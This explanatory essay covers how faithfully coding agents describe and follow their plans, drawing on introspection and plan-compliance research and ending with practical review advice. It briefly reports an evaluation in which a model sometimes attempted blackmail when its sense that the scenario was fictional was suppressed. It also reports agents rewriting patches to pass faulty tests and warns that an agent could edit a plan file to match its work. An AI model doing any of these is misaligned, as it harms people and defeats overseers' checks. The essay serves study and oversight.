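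An unfaithful plan can still guide the agent's changes. Suppose the agent explains that it will delete accounts immediately "because members expect privacy", when it really chose this because most similar code does the same. The stated reason is false, but the line "deletion takes effect immediately" stays in the conversation. A language model produces new text from the text before it, so that line can steer the agent when it writes the deletion code. The line about cancelling the monthly payment can also steer the agent, even though the developer asked for it herself and it therefore can't be a report of what the agent originally understood.

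An agent can also describe a constraint correctly and then break it twenty actions later. This may explain some of the broken constraints in the study by Tang and colleagues.

Compliance matters more than faithfulness for anything written in an approved plan, but faithfulness matters for what the plan leaves out. A developer relies on faithfulness when she trusts that a list of assumptions is complete, accepts the agent's reason for a choice, or asks the agent afterwards why it edited the wrong file.

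### Testing a stated reason

A developer can test a model's stated reason by changing something the model reads and seeing whether its choice changes. Suppose a project's notes include the line "We've had trouble with PostgreSQL", and the model plans to store data in plain files "because the app is small". The developer deletes the line and asks again in a new session. If the model now chooses PostgreSQL, the line probably influenced its first answer, and the model left that out of its stated reason. She needs several runs of each version, because the choice could vary by chance.

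This test takes too long for everyday use, but it may be worthwhile when an important decision depends on the agent's reasoning. It can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that the stated reason played no part. Researchers who can change a model's internal state have more direct tests.

### What models notice about their own states

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could report on their own activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was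 about.

The model had to report the injected thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

One failure is especially relevant to coding. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept shaped the answer even though the model denied noticing it. The prompt had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

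Models may be capable of more than this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a small amount of extra training let models detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and name the concept 71.2% of the time. The models hadn't seen these concepts in that training, and there were no false alarms.

These figures don't measure how likely a statement in a plan is to be true. The researchers planted a single foreign concept, while a coding agent's representation of its task includes a goal, files and constraints. The agent can also describe much of the task correctly without introspection, by rereading the request and the code. But the "ocean" reply is a reason to distrust denials such as "I'm not making any assumptions". The earlier prompt, which asks for each choice and an alternative, is safer.

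Lindsey also tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. In one example, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's own reply, then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So a model's account of its past behaviour can draw on its internal state as well as the visible text. The account can still be wrong, since the model hadn't chosen the word in either case. An agent's explanation of why it ignored plan mode could be wrong in the same way.

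### When reports and behaviour come apart

Newer research suggests that models can report on a small part of their processing much better than on the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They found the pattern for each word by averaging its effect over a thousand prompts, and called the collection of patterns the J-space.

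In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" pattern was active just before the answer. When the researchers swapped it for an equally strong "rugby" pattern, the model said "rugby".

They then checked whether the J-space matters more for such reports than the rest of the model's activity. They split the model's internal representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside it. Swapping in the J-space part of a new concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part, scaled to the same strength.

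The model also uses these patterns to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6, although neither word was in the question. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5. This is encouraging for anyone who asks a model to describe a task, because here the model uses the same patterns to reason and to report.

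But the model does other things without using the J-space. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. They also gave it text with fixed-length lines and replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| What the model had to do | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
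| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say how long the lines are | 46 | 65 |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Correct length | Same length |

After the swap, the model called the passage French but continued it in Spanish. A coding agent might likewise describe a project's naming convention correctly and then write names in another style out of habit. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers created the mismatch themselves and used only eight passages and eleven texts. Such a failure would resemble the potemkin results, in which models explained concepts they couldn't apply. For conventions, at least, an automatic style checker is a better test than a description.

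In the line-length experiment, numbers were almost absent from the J-space while the model continued the text, but they appeared when the question required the line length. A question can bring up information that the model was using but couldn't yet report, which is another reason to ask narrow questions about the code. It also means the model may put its description together in response to the question, so the description may not match what the model would have acted on if it hadn't been asked.

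Models can also argue for choices they wouldn't have made. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 about trade-offs with no agreed answer, such as animal welfare against cheap food, and started its reply with its less preferred option. The model then argued for that option in 88% of cases, even though the pattern for "BUT" was strongly active. When the reply started with a factual error or an obviously wrong answer about someone else's preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

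If a plan file already contains a design decision, perhaps from an earlier session, and a developer asks the agent to justify it, she may get a fluent argument for a choice the agent would have advised against. She can avoid this by asking the agent for options in a new session, before it sees the plan.

A model's behaviour can also depend on a belief it hasn't put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in the normal test, but sometimes did when the researchers switched those patterns off. A coding agent may similarly treat a project as an exercise without mentioning it, so it helps to tell the agent if real customers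 depend on the code.

The method finds patterns only for concepts that fit into a single token, so it can't find one for "CSV import must not change." The main experiments were on Anthropic's own models. Developers can't use the method on commercial models because it requires access to the activations, but Anthropic has released code that works on open models.

For coding tasks, the SWE-Clar comparison of explanations with finished code remains the most direct evidence that a description is informative about the work.

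### How researchers measure plan compliance

Usually, nothing forces an agent to follow a plan in the conversation. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely agents follow such plans. The study recorded 21,120 attempts to fix real bugs with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on code. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

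The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that reproduces the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patching), and run new tests on the result (validation). The researchers tried eight settings:

- the standard plan;
- no plan;
- the standard plan without reproduction;
- the standard plan without validation;
- the standard plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end;
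- the standard plan with a summary of changes added at the end;
- the standard plan with patching before reproduction;
- the standard plan repeated every five steps.

A program labelled each action with its phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions. The compliance score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

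PPC, plan phase compliance, is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carries out at least once.

Plan order compliance (POC) is the share of the plan's phases that the agent starts in the right relative order. It equals the length of the longest sequence of phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Only first occurrences count, so the agent can return to a phase later without losing points.

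Plan phase fidelity (PPF) measures whether the agent keeps to the kinds of work in the plan. It is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the trajectory combined.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts reproducing the bug at step 1, navigating at step 5, patching at step 8 and validating at step 10. The plan puts navigation before reproduction, so in the plan's order the starting steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these four form an increasing sequence, such as 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. The agent carries out all four planned phases and no others, so PPC and PPF are both 1.

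PC = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The agent got that seemingly good score without fixing the bug. In another example, the agent goes straight from navigation to patching and then stops. It carries out two of the four phases, so PPC is 0.5, and POC is also 0.5 because its denominator is still four. PC is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers PC through both PPC and POC, while adding one unplanned kind of work to an otherwise perfect run lowers PC only to about 0.93.

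The score records what kind of work the agent does, but not whether the work is right. An agent could score 1 by finding OpenRefine's import code, reproducing the TSV bug, turning off trimming for every format and testing a TSV file, even though this change would break CSV import.

### What happened when the plan changed

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed only slightly fewer, because they carried out much of the plan without being told to. The DeepSeek models often went straight from reading code to editing it, and DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell substantially.

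Liu and colleagues report that an incomplete plan was worse overall than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted patches without finding their mistakes. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool commands in the wrong format in 349 of 497 tasks. But it did the same in 413 tasks when the researchers merely added a summary at the end, so it may have been reacting to a changed prompt more than to a bad plan.

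GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction step. The agents seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that step. If an approved plan lists the edits but no tests, the agent may test less than it would have without a plan.

Following a plan can also prevent an agent from fixing a bug. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Many of these differences were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model remained after the researchers accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the agent following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though the solution may have been in its training data.

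Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. The paper says that the reminders reduced plan violations, but its compliance scores clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders may have helped mainly by bringing the agents back from side tasks that barely affect the compliance score, such as exploring unrelated folders.

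Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the standard plan more closely on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't, but the other two models showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, whose reports already contained enough information to locate the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal and not try to maximise it.

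Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. That comparison used only 31 tasks because the models could solve so few.

The main limitation here is that the researchers supplied the plan, putting the same generic phases in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. The models didn't write these plans, and no user approved them. An approved plan names particular files and constraints, which might make it easier to follow but also gives the agent more to get wrong. The four models are also well behind today's best, so the results are better evidence of how plans affect agents than of how often current agents follow them.

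Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied instructions that are closer to an approved plan. They wrote scripts to check whether 6,541 commits by coding agents followed the instructions in 621 versions of files such as AGENTS.md. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. If the same is true of approved plans, a developer who sees an agent follow five lines can't assume that it will follow the sixth. The scripts could check only instructions whose effects are visible in the changed files, so the results don't cover a rule such as "ask before deleting anything".

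### What gets lost between the plan and the code

Some systems have one agent write the plan and another write the code. In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three such systems on reworded versions of programming tasks the systems had already solved. The rewording was meant to preserve each task's meaning, but the systems failed between 7.9% and 83.3% of these tasks, depending on the system, model and benchmark.

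The researchers examined a sample of 150 failures. In 113 of them (75.3%), they judged the plan logically correct but found that the coding agent had implemented it wrongly, which they call the planner-coder gap. The plan was wrong in 23 cases, and the original task was ambiguous in the other 14.

These are the kinds of misunderstanding behind the 113 failures:

| What the coding agent got wrong | Share |
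|---|---|
| A central concept | 32.7% |
| When a condition applies | 22.1% |
| An edge case | 19.5% |
| Logic with several steps | 15.9% |
| A phrase about quantity or position | 9.7% |

The paper's example of a central concept is "remove all duplicates", a phrase with the same ambiguity that Lahiri describes. The planner copied the phrase without explaining it, and the coding agent chose the wrong meaning. It's debatable whether a plan this ambiguous counts as correct.

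In another task, the program had to add up some numbers and multiply the sum by the product of their signs, with special treatment for zero. The plan described the calculation but didn't explain the zero case, and the coding agent left that case out. So some of the loss occurs when the planner writes the plan.

To reduce the gap, Lyu and colleagues added a monitor agent between the two. It explains the plan's main concepts and quantities, splits up complicated steps, and works through three edge cases. After the coding agent finishes, the monitor checks the code against the explained plan. Adding the monitor and trying several wordings of the request together repaired 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures, depending on the setup.

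The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and newer models probably misread fewer plans. The 75.3% also covers only failures on reworded versions of tasks the systems had previously solved, not all coding failures. But the same loss could affect a single agent if its tool clears the planning conversation once the plan is approved.

### Scoring the goal, the plan and the actions separately

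When an agent fails, its developer needs to know whether to fix the plan or the way the agent follows it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate scores for whether the result meets the user's goal ("goal fulfilment"), whether the plan suits the goal ("plan quality") and whether the actions follow the plan ("plan adherence"). An agent can follow a bad plan perfectly, or ignore a good one and still get the right answer. Other scores cover matters such as tool choice and wasted effort.

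The researchers, most of whom work at Snowflake, applied these categories to 281 errors that people had found in the work of research agents. An error could belong to several categories. They linked 65 errors to plan adherence, meaning the agent departed from its plan, and only 14 to plan quality, meaning the plan itself was bad. Of the adherence errors, 52 were serious, compared with 3 of the plan-quality errors.

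That may not hold for software. The agents answered questions with web searches and other tools, and the study could not score plans on its coding tasks because the agent's records contained no explicit ones. A plan for changing code can also miss more hidden requirements than a plan for looking something up.

Jia and colleagues also had language models assign the scores, using a separate prompt for each category. The models' scores correlated with human scores at 0.92 for adherence and 0.67 for plan quality. This suggests a model can check work against a plan more reliably than it can judge the plan itself. The adherence judge caught 89% of the adherence errors people had found, but only 52% of the errors it flagged were among them. Some of the others were real errors that people had missed, so probably fewer than 48% of its flags were false alarms.

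### Holding the work to an approved plan

The developer can start by saving the approved plan in a file, along with the exact wording of her original request so the agent can consult it where the plan is vague. For any term with two possible meanings, the file should include an example with the expected result. She should also keep her own copy, because an agent that can edit the file could change the plan to match its work.

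During long work, the agent needs to return to the file. Repeating the plan every five steps helped in the study by Liu and colleagues, but a person can't sit and count actions. It is easier to tie the reminder to the plan's own steps:

> Before each step, reread `plan.md` and tell me which line you're about to carry out. If a line turns out to be wrong or impossible, stop and show me what you found. Don't change the goal, the constraints or the tests yourself. If the same test fails three times, stop and check whether the test is right.

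The last sentence is for agents that keep changing a patch to satisfy a faulty test. Any small number would do in place of three. The agent shouldn't stop for every difference from the plan. If a function has moved to another file, the agent can note the change and continue. It should stop if it can't cancel a member's payment in the way the plan assumes, because the alternatives affect what members pay.

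These instructions are also text that the agent may ignore, so the developer still has to compare the finished diff with the plan. A new session can do the first pass:

> Here are the original request, the approved plan and the diff. For each line of the plan, cite the change or test that carries it out, or write "not found". Then list every change that the plan doesn't call for. Don't judge whether the plan is good.

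Because such a check can raise false alarms, the developer should look at each cited change herself. For the gym, the comparison might look like this invented example:

| Approved plan | What the diff contains | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a delete button with a confirmation box | Both are there | Accept |
| Cancel the monthly payment before deleting anything | The code erases the payment details first | Correct the order |
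| If cancelling fails, keep the account and show an error | The code records the error and deletes the account anyway | Correct it |
| Don't change past invoices | No edits to the invoice code | Run the invoice test |
| Not in the plan | A new table of deleted members | Ask why it's there, or remove it |

The wrong order is serious because the code may need the payment details to cancel the payment. If they are gone, the cancellation fails, the code deletes the account anyway, and the former member keeps paying.

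The invoice line needs a test even though the diff doesn't touch the invoice code. Some databases are set to delete a member's invoices along with the member, and that setting could be years old. The developer can check by deleting a test account that has an invoice and seeing whether the invoice is still there.
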